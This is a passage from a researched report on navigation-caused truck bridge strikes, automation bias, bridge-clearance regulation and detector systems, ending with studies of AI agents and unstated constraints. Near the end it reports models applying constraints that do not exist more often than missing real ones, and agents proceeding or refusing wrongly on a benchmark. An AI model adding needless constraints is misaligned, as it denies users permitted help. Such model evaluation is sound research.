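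Forty-four of the incidents were fatal, killing 52 people in all, and another 23 caused serious injury. Ninety were crashes, 31 left people stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. In the other 12, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed. Fifty-seven percent of the crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 15 percent in a national sample of crashes reported to US police. Drivers most often hit buildings, walls or guardrails on roads that were too narrow, and low bridges were another common obstacle.

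The coders could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents.

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Road surface, width or other physical feature missing or wrong | 30 |
| Clearance height missing or wrong | 17 |
| Other road information missing or wrong, such as traffic rules or closures | 17 |
| Confusing instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unclear route preference, such as "shortest" | 18 |
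| Wrong destination chosen from similar names | 8 |
| Address or place name put in the wrong location | 7 |
| Road or other feature missing or wrong on the map | 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, missing road-characteristics data contributed to over 24 percent of the incidents. That figure covers the 30 cases in the first row and excludes low bridges, which account for another 14 percent. It is a share of the incidents with a known cause; the 30 cases are 19 percent of all 158 incidents. The first three rows together make up 53 percent of the known causes, and trucks were especially prone to problems of this type. "Missing or wrong" covers several of the five kinds of gap, and news reports rarely include enough detail about the device to tell them apart.

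News reports cannot show how often navigation leads people into danger, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many trips ended safely. They may also over-represent deaths, although Lin and colleagues note that when a driver dies without witnesses, nobody may learn that navigation played a part. About 97 percent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. The stated cause is the journalist's account, often based on the word of a driver with a reason to blame the device, as in the New York police interviews. Drivers who see the height sign and turn round do not make the news, so the corpus cannot show how often people catch the error.

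The reports give some idea of what the drivers were thinking. One woman who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area and assumed the road was fine. A British family who spent four days stuck on a muddy road in Australia thought the device had found a shortcut. People who don't know an area can take a strange route as evidence that the device has information they lack. Where the coders could tell, 78 percent of the incidents involved people from outside the area. But people use navigation more when they are away from home, so this figure does not show that strangers are more likely to follow a bad instruction.

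### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow an automated aid despite evidence that it is wrong. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A truck driver who obeys a spoken instruction and drives past a height sign makes a commission error. A driver who has stopped looking for height signs because the truck's navigator normally beeps before low bridges makes an omission error when the beep doesn't come. If a bridge's clearance is missing from the navigator's data, both errors can happen at once, because the navigator directs the truck under the bridge and gives no alert.

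In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

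Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka also gives these results as 65 and 97 percent accuracy, but 2.44 misses out of six would be 59 percent.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82 percent when it was actually 94.

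The aid also improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, a car navigation app works well on most trips, so drivers have little reason to stop relying on it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which made no difference to either kind of error. Adding a second person to monitor the screen did not help, nor did training that told students they must verify every instruction. Training that described the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. Students in a simulator risk nothing, and people might be more careful with a real aircraft, but Skitka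 reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel study of two-person pilot crews.

Driving experiments have found similar behaviour. In a 2013 simulator study by Kennedy and Bliss, a navigation aid gave five correct instructions and then told drivers to make an illegal left turn. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes report in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* that 79.5 percent made the turn despite clear signs. Of those who turned, 72.7 percent (about 58 percent of all drivers) said they did so because of the device. The others who turned may have missed the sign.

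Kennedy and colleagues tested whether the aid's stated reliability changes how drivers behave. Forty-one students drove a simulated ambulance twice, once after hearing that the aid was 75 percent reliable and once after hearing 95 percent. The stated reliability had no significant effect on speed, distance, time or success. The test was fairly weak because the only instruction that departed from the route the students had learned still led to a workable route, so following it did little harm.

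A crew can make an omission error even when it has other ways to check its position. Johnson, Shea and Holloway describe the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*. About half an hour after the ship left port, its GPS lost the satellite signal. The system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, and stopped correcting for wind and current. It sounded an alarm for about a second and displayed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning. All the officers of the watch knew what the letters meant, but testified that they had not seen them that night. The ship was 17 miles off course when it ran aground near Nantucket.

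The master had required the officers to plot the position by hand as well, but they took the positions from the GPS, so their plots agreed with the screen and seemed to confirm it. A truck driver who compares routes from two phone apps has the same problem if neither app accounts for height.

### Attention and the road ahead

Navigation can also make drivers less likely to notice signs that its directions are wrong. Lin and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by Leshed and others in which drivers who used GPS became disengaged from their surroundings, and a laboratory simulation suggesting that navigation aids may impair people's memory of the places they pass. Some drivers in the news reports were not looking at the road. Distraction contributed to 21 of the deadly incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature not needed for navigation, such as the zoom.

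The effect depends on how the device gives its instructions. In *Driving with navigational instructions* (Dalton, Agarwal and colleagues, 2013), 25 students drove in a simulator while watching for pedestrians. Simple spoken directions did not significantly interfere with their driving, but more complex ones did. In a separate questionnaire, 12 of 16 regular users said they looked at the screen only to clarify, expand on or remind themselves of what they had heard.

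This makes it hard to warn a driver about missing data. A driver who mostly listens may miss a text message such as Google's draft, "No trailer data on part of route", while a spoken explanation of which road lacks which measurement could distract them just before a turn. A warning before departure would avoid both problems, but the driver might have forgotten it by the time they reach the bridge.

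### Drivers who overrule the device

Cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail in Herisau, Switzerland, that is closed to vehicles. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, attributes this to drivers following GPS instead of paying attention to signs. The foundation funds a University of St. Gallen team led by Johannes Schöning, who also worked on the "Death by GPS" study. The team collected 90 incidents from English-language news published between 2010 and 2023. Heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads not built for them, caused a third of the traffic disruptions. The Herisau account comes from residents who spoke to a broadcaster, and nobody has counted the drivers who saw the sign there and turned back.

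Many drivers do overrule their satellite navigation. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 UK drivers, 91 percent of whom used it at least occasionally. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* (2026) reports that 89 percent of these users said they sometimes ignored its directions, while 12 percent followed them without question. Of those who ignored directions, 84 percent said the decision had turned out well.

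The RAC survey need not contradict the simulator results, because its drivers were overruling the device to get there faster. A driver who knows that a certain road jams at five o'clock has a reason to reject the route, but a driver in a strange town, or one who has never had to think about headroom, does not. Many of the RAC drivers had also followed directions into trouble, and 19 percent said they had nearly become stuck in a dead end that was hard to reverse out of. Survey answers probably also overstate drivers' independence, since few people like to describe themselves as obedient to a machine.

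Past success with an app can make following it seem safer than it is. Suppose someone has followed 500 routes in a car and none was dangerous. If each route had a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.6 percent, so the driver can reasonably conclude that dangerous routes are rarer than that for a car. But these trips don't show whether the app avoids low bridges, because a car fits under practically all of them. If the same person rents a truck, the good record no longer applies, even though nothing on the screen looks different.

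### Advice from language models

Chatbot users often have nothing like a height sign in view to contradict a wrong answer. Their only clue may be the answer's wording, which tends to be confident. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research showing that people interpret a plain statement with no expression of doubt as confident. An answer that omits a constraint because the model did not account for it is normally worded this way.

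Adding a confidence rating changes people's judgements only slightly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, with various indicators of confidence or sources. On average, participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62, still above the middle of the scale. Participants only judged a screenshot, and they might have reacted more strongly to the indicator if they had been about to take the drug.

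People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. That reading is dangerous when the tool is missing a constraint. A model can be highly and correctly confident about the fastest route for a car, but its confidence score does not indicate whether the user is driving a car.

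Stating uncertainty has worked better in some experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, or people's acceptance of wrong answers. It is hard to do this without also making people reject correct answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The trial tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but none generally helped people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

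The same review describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People overrelied less when sources were cited or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies. A source or a contradiction gives the reader something specific to check, which a general warning does not.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people check chatbot answers in everyday use. Its 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users, installed a browser extension in which a second AI model reviewed every answer. For the first week the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second week it put a notice under each answer that either described the problems or read "No issues detected". Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But participants questioned, challenged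 or asked to see sources for 10.8 percent of flagged answers in the second week, compared with 8.7 percent in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The logs would not show users looking something up elsewhere. However, participants reported verifying things slightly less often in the second week, which suggests there was no surge in outside checking.

Some users also took the absence of a warning as reassurance. One told Elangovan and colleagues that the extension made them more comfortable trusting answers without a flag, and another admitted to sometimes not thinking to check when there was no flag. These users risk the kind of omission error Skitka measured. A warning system that catches some missing constraints could make people less careful about the ones it doesn't catch.

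A much larger study of real conversations also found only a weak link between stated uncertainty and checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' next messages. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7 percent of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was about 10 percent higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain answers were also followed by somewhat fewer outright objections. These are associations in recorded chats, so they do not show what the wording caused, and many users who carried on may have checked elsewhere.

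People who trust a tool most may be the least likely to catch its mistakes. In an information-search experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), users with more trust in chatbots, and more familiarity with them, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot had given a wrong one. Trust did help users when the chatbot was right.

### Can the user be the safeguard?

None of these experiments reproduces the case of the 13-foot-6 truck, where the tool gives a clear instruction and no sign that a limit is missing. The unannounced events in Skitka's simulator come closest. The students had accurate gauges, a short list of things to watch for and a warning that the aid could miss some of them, yet they missed about four in ten of these events. A rental-truck driver sees a road sign for a few seconds and may not know to watch for height limits. Drivers may be more careful than the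 students because they could hit a real bridge, but nobody appears to have measured how often drivers catch the error.

Users are better able to catch a tool's mistakes when they know the constraint and have another source for it. A professional driver who has measured the load and planned the route on a truck map can use a car app for traffic information and ignore it whenever it conflicts with the map. A chatbot user who knows which limit matters can state it or ask about it. However, people with this knowledge need protection least. A novice may not know that there is anything to ask, and research on general reminders to verify suggests that another reminder is unlikely to help.

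## What do commercial-routing rules require, and have they worked?

In the United States and Britain, the driver and the trucking company are legally responsible for keeping a truck away from low bridges, and the road's owner is responsible for putting up signs. Neither country requires makers of consumer navigation apps to include bridge heights. The rules therefore rely heavily on drivers, but people who use an automated aid often miss what it leaves out.

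### Who must know what in the United States

Federal rules require truck drivers to obey local traffic laws, including posted height and weight limits, and make the carrier, the company that operates the truck, responsible for its drivers' compliance. In 2013, the maximum federal fine for ignoring a posted restriction was $11,000 for a carrier and $2,750 for a driver, according to FMCSA answers reprinted in Bus Digest's *Preventing Bridge Strikes* (2013). By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised these maximums to $19,246 and $4,812. State fines and bridge repair costs are additional.

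J. J. Keller's *Penalties and fines* lists a similar maximum, $19,389, for a carrier that knowingly lets a driver break the rules at a railway crossing. But a driver convicted of getting stuck on a crossing for lack of ground clearance loses their commercial licence for at least 60 days. Federal law has no equivalent disqualification for lack of headroom.

The national sign manual requires road owners to post a low-clearance sign wherever a bridge clears the state's maximum vehicle height by less than 12 inches. In a state with a limit of 13 feet 6 inches, that means a sign for every bridge lower than 14 feet 6 inches.

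A designated truck route may not have enough overhead clearance for every truck. States must admit trucks of standard width and length on the National Network, a federal system of highways, but federal law leaves height limits to the states. Many warehouses are also some distance from the network, on roads where local restrictions apply.

The rules are stricter for hazardous cargo than for ordinary trucks, which may use any road not closed to them. Under Part 397, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR Parts 390-397* (2013), carriers must use the routes that states designate for such cargo. Where no route is designated, they must avoid crowded areas, tunnels and narrow streets unless there is no practicable alternative, and convenience does not justify an exception. For certain explosives, the carrier must also give the driver a written route plan to follow.

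Loads above the legal size need a state permit, usually for a particular route. Very tall loads often need an escort vehicle in front, with a pole set slightly higher than the load. If the pole hits something, the truck has to stop, so the escort can catch a wrong clearance figure in a database. But the truck that brought down the Skagit River bridge had a permit and an escort. Federal investigators found that the carrier and driver had planned the route poorly, the state had not properly evaluated the permit request, and a phone call had distracted the escort driver.

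In the Netherlands, public authorities do more of the checking. The vehicle authority, RDW, reviews the proposed route, subtracts 15 centimetres from the lowest measured clearance and sends the application to the agencies that run the roads. RDW decides 80 percent of cases within five working days, according to Carrasco and colleagues. It says errors, and therefore strikes, are rare, but it does not track whether trucks follow the permitted route.

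### The advice to use truck navigation

No federal rule requires truck drivers to use truck navigation. FMCSA's *GPS Selection Guide For CMVs*, a 2013 sun-visor card, recommends it. The card tells drivers to enter their vehicle's dimensions, axle weights and hazardous cargo, and then to follow the recommended route. It also says to always obey road signs, especially when a sign shows a restriction that the navigation missed. This is sensible advice, but drivers who follow it must rely on a device while watching for its mistakes, which the students in Skitka's simulator found hard.

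FMCSA (2014) promised to consider the choice of navigation system when it wrote its training rule for new commercial drivers. The final rule's curriculum for tractor-trailer drivers, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 380*, requires instructors to teach how to identify restricted routes and the pros and cons of GPS and trip-routing software. It does not require drivers to choose a truck navigation system. Instructors must cover every topic, but the rule sets no minimum hours for classroom theory, so a few minutes on GPS could be enough. Most people who rent a moving truck never take the course, because the usual models don't require a commercial licence.

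### Britain's cab notice and good-practice guides

Britain has no general legal limit on vehicle height, so a driver cannot assume that a vehicle will fit under an unsigned bridge just because its size is legal. Highway authorities must sign any bridge with less than 5.03 metres of clearance. A vehicle more than three metres high must normally display its height in the cab, though Carrasco and colleagues give an older threshold of 3.66 metres. The displayed height will be wrong if loading changes it and nobody updates the notice.

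Network Rail's official good-practice guides therefore recommend more than a height notice. Drivers should measure the vehicle and load before every journey, partly because a truck's suspension can rise when the load is lighter. Carriers should check at the gate that the height matches the notice, assess every route for risk, make sure satellite navigation suits heavy trucks, and help drivers find another route when a road closes.

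The guides are not law, but carriers have strong reasons to follow them. Britain's traffic commissioners license carriers and can stop them from operating. In 2020 the senior commissioner reminded the industry that bridge strikes could lead to this. After trucks from the logistics company XPO hit bridges several times, a commissioner asked what the company was doing to prevent more strikes. XPO then commissioned a warning system for its cabs.

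| Who | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Obey posted limits and any permit or hazardous-cargo route | Obey signs and have the correct height in the cab |
| Carrier | Make sure drivers comply; write route plans for certain explosives | Keep the cab notice correct; guidance adds gate checks, route checks and suitable navigation |
| Road owner | Sign bridges with less than 12 inches to spare above the state's height limit | Sign bridges lower than 5.03 metres |
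| Maker of a consumer app | No specific duty | No specific duty |

### Rules aimed at the app

The European Union has gone further. According to Carrasco and colleagues, Delegated Regulation 2022/670 requires road authorities to supply traffic restrictions in standard formats and navigation platforms to incorporate them. It takes effect in stages and will cover all roads from 1 January 2028. This should help with missing fields and blank values on the map, but an app still needs the truck's height to determine whether it fits under a bridge.

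The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Regulating the Operation of Global Positioning Systems and Navigation Applications* (2025) has the same difficulty. The bill would prohibit apps from redirecting heavy vehicles onto local roads and require them to provide height restrictions. An app that treats every user as a car driver cannot identify the heavy vehicles it must not redirect. The bill went to the legislature's transportation committee in January 2025.

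New York Governor David Paterson's 2009 bill would have required truckers who used GPS to choose a device from a state list of approved truck systems. A driver with an unapproved device could have faced a $500 fine, 15 days in jail and the impounding of the truck. Makers of car navigation systems would have faced no penalty.

Kendra Adams, who led the state's trucking association, told Fuetsch that New York could not require equipment on out-of-state vehicles, because federal law governs interstate trucking. The state transport department replied that the governor's lawyers had considered this. If Adams was right, the mandate would not have covered the out-of-state drivers who, by her committee's account, caused most of the strikes. Approving a device would also have required checking the quality of its map data, since truck navigators can also be missing clearance data.

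The mandate does not appear to have become law. A later governor, Andrew Cuomo, proposed a crackdown on drivers who violate height limits, according to *Low bridges claim plenty of victims*, a blog post by Drivewyze, which sells in-cab alerts.

### The Bridges Not Bumpers Act

In December 2025, George Latimer of New York, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and three other members of Congress introduced the *Bridges not Bumpers Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would create a working group of federal and state agencies, trucking organisations, navigation producers, police, railroads and truck-rental companies. The Secretary of Transportation would have to issue regulations implementing the group's recommendations within a year of receiving them, but the bill sets no deadline for the recommendations. Its text also does not contain the requirement mentioned in its official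 description, which refers to "requiring bridge clearance information in certain GPS navigation devices".

The group would have to recommend how to add truck restrictions to navigation tools and how to fund this. It would also have to consider liability for inaccurate data, and how rental companies could label their vehicles' height and weight and tell customers the height. The rental provisions would help people the training rule doesn't cover.

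The bill would also authorise $5 million for a national clearinghouse, and $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for research grants. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the short-line railroads' association said it expected the bill to provide an accessible bridge inventory and put bridge heights in GPS units. But the bill's text describes the clearinghouse as a store of data and best practices for preventing strikes. The clearinghouse is modelled on a prototype in the National Academies guide that would estimate the risk of a strike from the features of a bridge and road. Such estimates could help a carrier avoid high-risk routes and a state decide which bridge to fix, but a navigation app needs current clearances for individual roads. One respondent to the National Academies survey, the trucking insurance firm Joe Morten & Son, asked for regular remeasurement of bridges and a database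 "that is updated nationally". The bill could lead to such a database but does not guarantee one.

The American Trucking Associations supports the Bridges not Bumpers Act but says drivers are responsible for reading signs, according to FreightWaves' *New legislation tackles truck-bridge crashes*. The bill had eight co-sponsors by 17 December 2025, according to Land Line's *House bill targets bridge strikes from large trucks* (2025). As of June 2026, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Bridges not Bumpers Act of 2025* was the bill's referral to House subcommittees on 2 February. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

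### Who pays when an official clearance is wrong?

The most contentious part of the bill is one sentence that would make a "GPS administrator" immune from civil liability for injuries resulting from the inclusion of clearance heights provided by a state or the federal government. The bill does not define "GPS administrator", which presumably means a navigation provider but could also cover a company that only supplies map data.

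The argument for immunity is that fear of lawsuits keeps useful data out of navigation products. This has happened in Ireland, where Irish Rail and the national roads agency engaged companies to develop and maintain platforms for maps of bridge and tunnel heights. The companies withdrew because of liability, and the agencies now distribute the data themselves.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a US federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, which publishes aviation charts, after a cargo plane flew into a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen had based its chart on a government landing procedure. The court held that the company could be liable for a defective product even if the mistake was in the government's procedure. An app company that copies a state's bridge heights might face similar liability, although a court might not consider a phone app a product like a printed chart.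 In 2011 a Utah court dismissed a claim against Google by a pedestrian who was hit by a car while following its walking directions, because it found that Google owed her no duty.

The case against immunity is that people injured because of an error in official data could be unable to sue the navigation provider, as congress.wiki notes in its summary of the bill. They could still sue the driver or carrier, but governments often have legal protections too. Immunity would also weaken the provider's incentive to check official figures against road signs and drivers' reports. The federal government warns against using its own bridge inventory for route clearance, yet the bill would apparently protect a provider that did so.

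The bill's immunity most clearly covers a wrong value that came from a government. It less clearly covers a provider that copies 11 feet 8 inches as 13 feet 8, or one that has the correct figure but ignores it to find a route. An app with no bridge heights would get no protection, though it may not need any if courts find that such apps owe users no duty. Immunity would therefore remove one reason to leave heights out, but would not require providers to include them. Congress could make immunity conditional on correcting reported errors and marking unknown clearances, but the bill has no such condition.

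### Signs and bridge markings

Research by New York's transport department found that adding more signs was not effective, according to Hodge and Promisel. They recommended better-placed signs on the ramps that lead to the parkways. Drivers can still turn away at the ramp but may have no exit before the bridge once they are on the parkway.

Drivers may also doubt posted clearances. Some agencies post less than the measured clearance to allow for shifting loads and changes in tyre pressure. Drivers who discover this margin at one bridge may assume the same margin at the next, where the sign may give the exact height. Agencies told Carrasco and colleagues that some drivers tied bamboo sticks above their cabs and noted where the sticks broke to find a structure's actual height.

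New York City put high-visibility markings on the faces of some bridges in 2008. Hodge and Promisel reported the results in January 2010:

| Site | Change in strikes |
|---|---|
| FDR Drive at East 60th Street | −56% |
| Belt Parkway | −30% |
| Westchester Avenue over the Hutchinson River Parkway | +7% |

They called the markings promising but said it was too early for a definite conclusion. That caution was justified, because one site can have very few strikes in a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that strikes at a site fell from nine to four in equal periods, a drop of 56 percent. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable about 13 percent of the time.

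Strikes were also falling across the city. New York had 98 truck-bridge incidents in 2008 and 73 in 2009 up to 2 December, a full-year pace of about 79, or roughly a fifth fewer. The treated bridges contributed to that fall, but some of their improvement might have happened without the markings. If the city chose bridges that had just had unusually bad years, their counts would probably have dropped anyway.

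A Dutch test suggests that a message about the driver's own vehicle works better than a general one. At the Velsertunnel, the road agency Rijkswaterstaat added a sign that showed drivers of over-height trucks a picture of their own truck. The number of over-height vehicles on the road to the tunnel fell by 20 percent, and the number that had to stop at the entrance fell by 40 percent. Carrasco and colleagues do not give the counts behind these percentages or say how long the test ran.

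### Height detectors

The Amiens Street railway bridge in Dublin is the clearest success among the sites that Carrasco and colleagues visited. Trucks had hit it 46 times in ten years. In 2020 Irish Rail installed pairs of sensors on the approaches. A vehicle has to break both beams to trigger a warning, so birds and snow don't cause false alarms. A lit sign before the first junction then directs the driver right. A second sign, timed for the truck's likely arrival at the last junction before the bridge, directs the driver left, while a large video screen on the bridge switches from advertisements to a warning.

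No strikes had occurred by June 2024 since the installation. At the old rate of 4.6 a year, about 16 would have occurred in those three and a half years. If strikes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹⁶, or roughly one in nine million. Traffic fell during the pandemic, but that could hardly explain the whole change.

The detector measures the truck, so it works whether the driver has a car navigation app, a wrong vehicle profile or no navigation at all. It also warns the driver while they can still turn off.

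London has had similar success at a tunnel that vehicles used to damage every few weeks. Transport for London combined detectors and progressive warnings with a red light, a gate and an escape ramp back to the other carriageway. If a driver doesn't move, staff can give instructions over a loudspeaker. The tunnel then went three years without damage. Because the measures work together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

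Stopping every suspicious vehicle can be disruptive in a tunnel that carries 70,000 vehicles a day. Dutch tunnels use a similar sequence of warnings, followed by a barrier. Rijkswaterstaat says that the truck drives through anyway in 80 percent of alarms, and that 10 percent of those that stop are too high. If the 10 percent is a share of the trucks that stop, 100 alarms lead to 20 stops, and only two of those trucks are too high. Clearing an alarm can take 15 to 20 minutes. At one Irish tunnel, adding lidar to the existing sensors increased false alarms and closures, and the operator recently stopped using it.

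### Alerts and procedures in the cab

XPO's British system stores the height of each tractor and trailer in a radio tag. A device in the cab reads the tags, uses the greater height and warns the driver when the truck is within about 60 seconds of a bridge that is too low. Drivers don't have to enter the height, which removes one common source of error. But the stored height is fixed, so the system would miss a load or crane arm that rises above it.

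By June 2024 the system had given more than a million alerts to the drivers of 650 XPO vehicles, none of which had hit a bridge since getting it. On average, drivers heard three alerts before they acted. The number of alerts doesn't measure prevented strikes, because that many trucks could not have been about to hit bridges. Britain has about half a million trucks and some 1,700 railway-bridge strikes a year, so 650 average trucks would have roughly two strikes a year. XPO's record is encouraging, but a year without strikes would not be remarkable for a fleet of this size. XPO's own strike rate before it installed the system would be a better baseline.

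During testing, the developers added a light that shows when the device has lost its data connection, so drivers would not mistake silence for a clear road. Quebec applies the same principle to trucks with dump bodies, which can strike a bridge if left raised. Its rule requires the warning to come on if a sensor fails while the dump body is not fully lowered. The rule has been in force since 2020, but the province has no data yet on whether it has reduced strikes.

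Tesco, a British supermarket chain, relies more on procedure. Its bridge strikes increased after it introduced taller vehicles in 2019, with unexpected diversions among the leading causes. Drivers must now follow the company's own route guidance and may not use another product. If a road is closed, they must stop, call the company and get new directions step by step. Managers also check vehicles at the gate. Strikes fell in 2023 and 2024. Tesco mainly credits driver awareness, but it combined training with routing, measurement and checks by other people, so nobody can separate their effects.

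### Where instructions fall short

FMCSA believes that drivers can avoid bridge strikes by paying closer attention to signs and using only truck or bus navigation. Many strikes could be avoided this way, but telling drivers to do so won't necessarily prevent them. Even when a truck hits the bells or chains that some agencies hang at the height of a bridge, many drivers don't hear them or don't realise what the noise means.

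Height detectors placed where drivers can still turn off before the bridge have better results, though these come mostly from the agencies that installed them. Such detectors are also practical only at selected sites. Ten bridges account for 28 percent of strikes on Irish Rail's network, so even perfect detectors at all ten would leave 72 percent of strikes. Network Rail considers about 9,000 of its bridges at risk, and most will have to rely for years on signs, correct vehicle heights and suitable routes. Carriers can make those precautions more dependable by having someone other than the driver check the height and route before departure, and by giving the driver someone to call when the planned road is closed. People who rent a truck for a weekend usually have no one to check their plans or to call.

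## Do foundation-model agents overlook constraints they were not told?

Foundation-model agents often overlook unstated constraints, although the newest ones usually stop when they see a hint of one. Unlike a car router with no height field, an agent can use what it learned in training, ask for the truck's height or look up the clearance. But it may do none of these things when the request contains no reminder of the constraint.

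### Knowledge that a model does not apply

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), one chatbot called the question trickier than it sounds and still recommended walking.

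The choice of route for the truck is a similar problem. In both cases, there is an obvious reason to choose one option (the walk is short, or the route takes nine minutes instead of 14), but an unstated fact rules that option out.

Li and colleagues measured how that fact enters the decision. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, preferred walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Let s(d) be the log-odds of walking over driving at distance d. A model that treated the car as indispensable would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

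s(d, car wash) ≈ s(d, coffee shop) + δ,

where δ is a negative constant. The need for the car made walking less attractive by a similar amount at every distance, and six of the seven models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. They behaved like a router that attaches a penalty to a forbidden road instead of deleting it. If models treat bridges the same way, an agent will be more likely to recommend a low road the more time it saves.

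A model can also answer "drive" out of habit, without taking the car into account. To separate habit from reasoning, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or so. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Let p₁ be how often a model picks the option the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p₀ how often it picks that option when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is p₁ − p₀, so a model that always picks that option scores zero. The table shows four of the ten models.

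| Respondent | p₁ (constraint applies) | p₀ (constraint absent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

All ten models applied a constraint that did not exist more often than they missed a real one. The human score overstates human performance, because the raters' answers also determined which questions stayed in the test.

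The low bridge may be an easier case than the car wash. In a broader set of questions, 14 models scored an average of 61.5 percent when an object had to be at the destination, but between 82 and 93 percent on other types, including questions where the chosen means cannot do the job, as is arguably true of a truck too tall for its route.

Telling a model to look for constraints does not reliably help. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by four points. When GPT-5.4 first had to list the necessary conditions, it applied absent constraints five points more often and caught hardly any more real ones. Instructions that work on their own can also fail inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials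 when given a set of reasoning instructions. With the same instructions inside a production prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

In all of these cases, the models failed to apply a constraint that was already part of the information they contained, such as the fact that a car wash requires a car.

### Eight reasons for an agent to stop

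Agents also have to notice problems in the middle of a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they decline to act or answer when something needed is missing or wrong. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software, such as booking travel or sending payments. An agent can complete one version of each pair, while the other contains a single change that makes going ahead a mistake. To pass the pair, the agent must complete the sound version and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that ignores the change and acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

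The 17 models passed an average of 45.7 percent of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 percent, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models completed 81 percent of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59 percent of the tasks they should not have completed.

The eight scenarios correspond roughly to the five kinds of gap. The last column gives the average across all 17 models.

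| What the agent faces | Nearest kind of gap | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| It has no suitable tool | No field for the constraint | 67% |
| A tool fails during the task | Blank value | 56% |
| A risk comes to light during the task | Constraint held but not applied | 55% |
| The request omits a needed detail | Equipment not described | 51% |
| The request fits more than one action | Equipment not described | 39% |
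| The action has very serious consequences | No close match | 36% |
| The requirements contradict one another | Constraint held but not applied | 33% |
| Two pieces of evidence conflict | Wrong or stale value | 28% |

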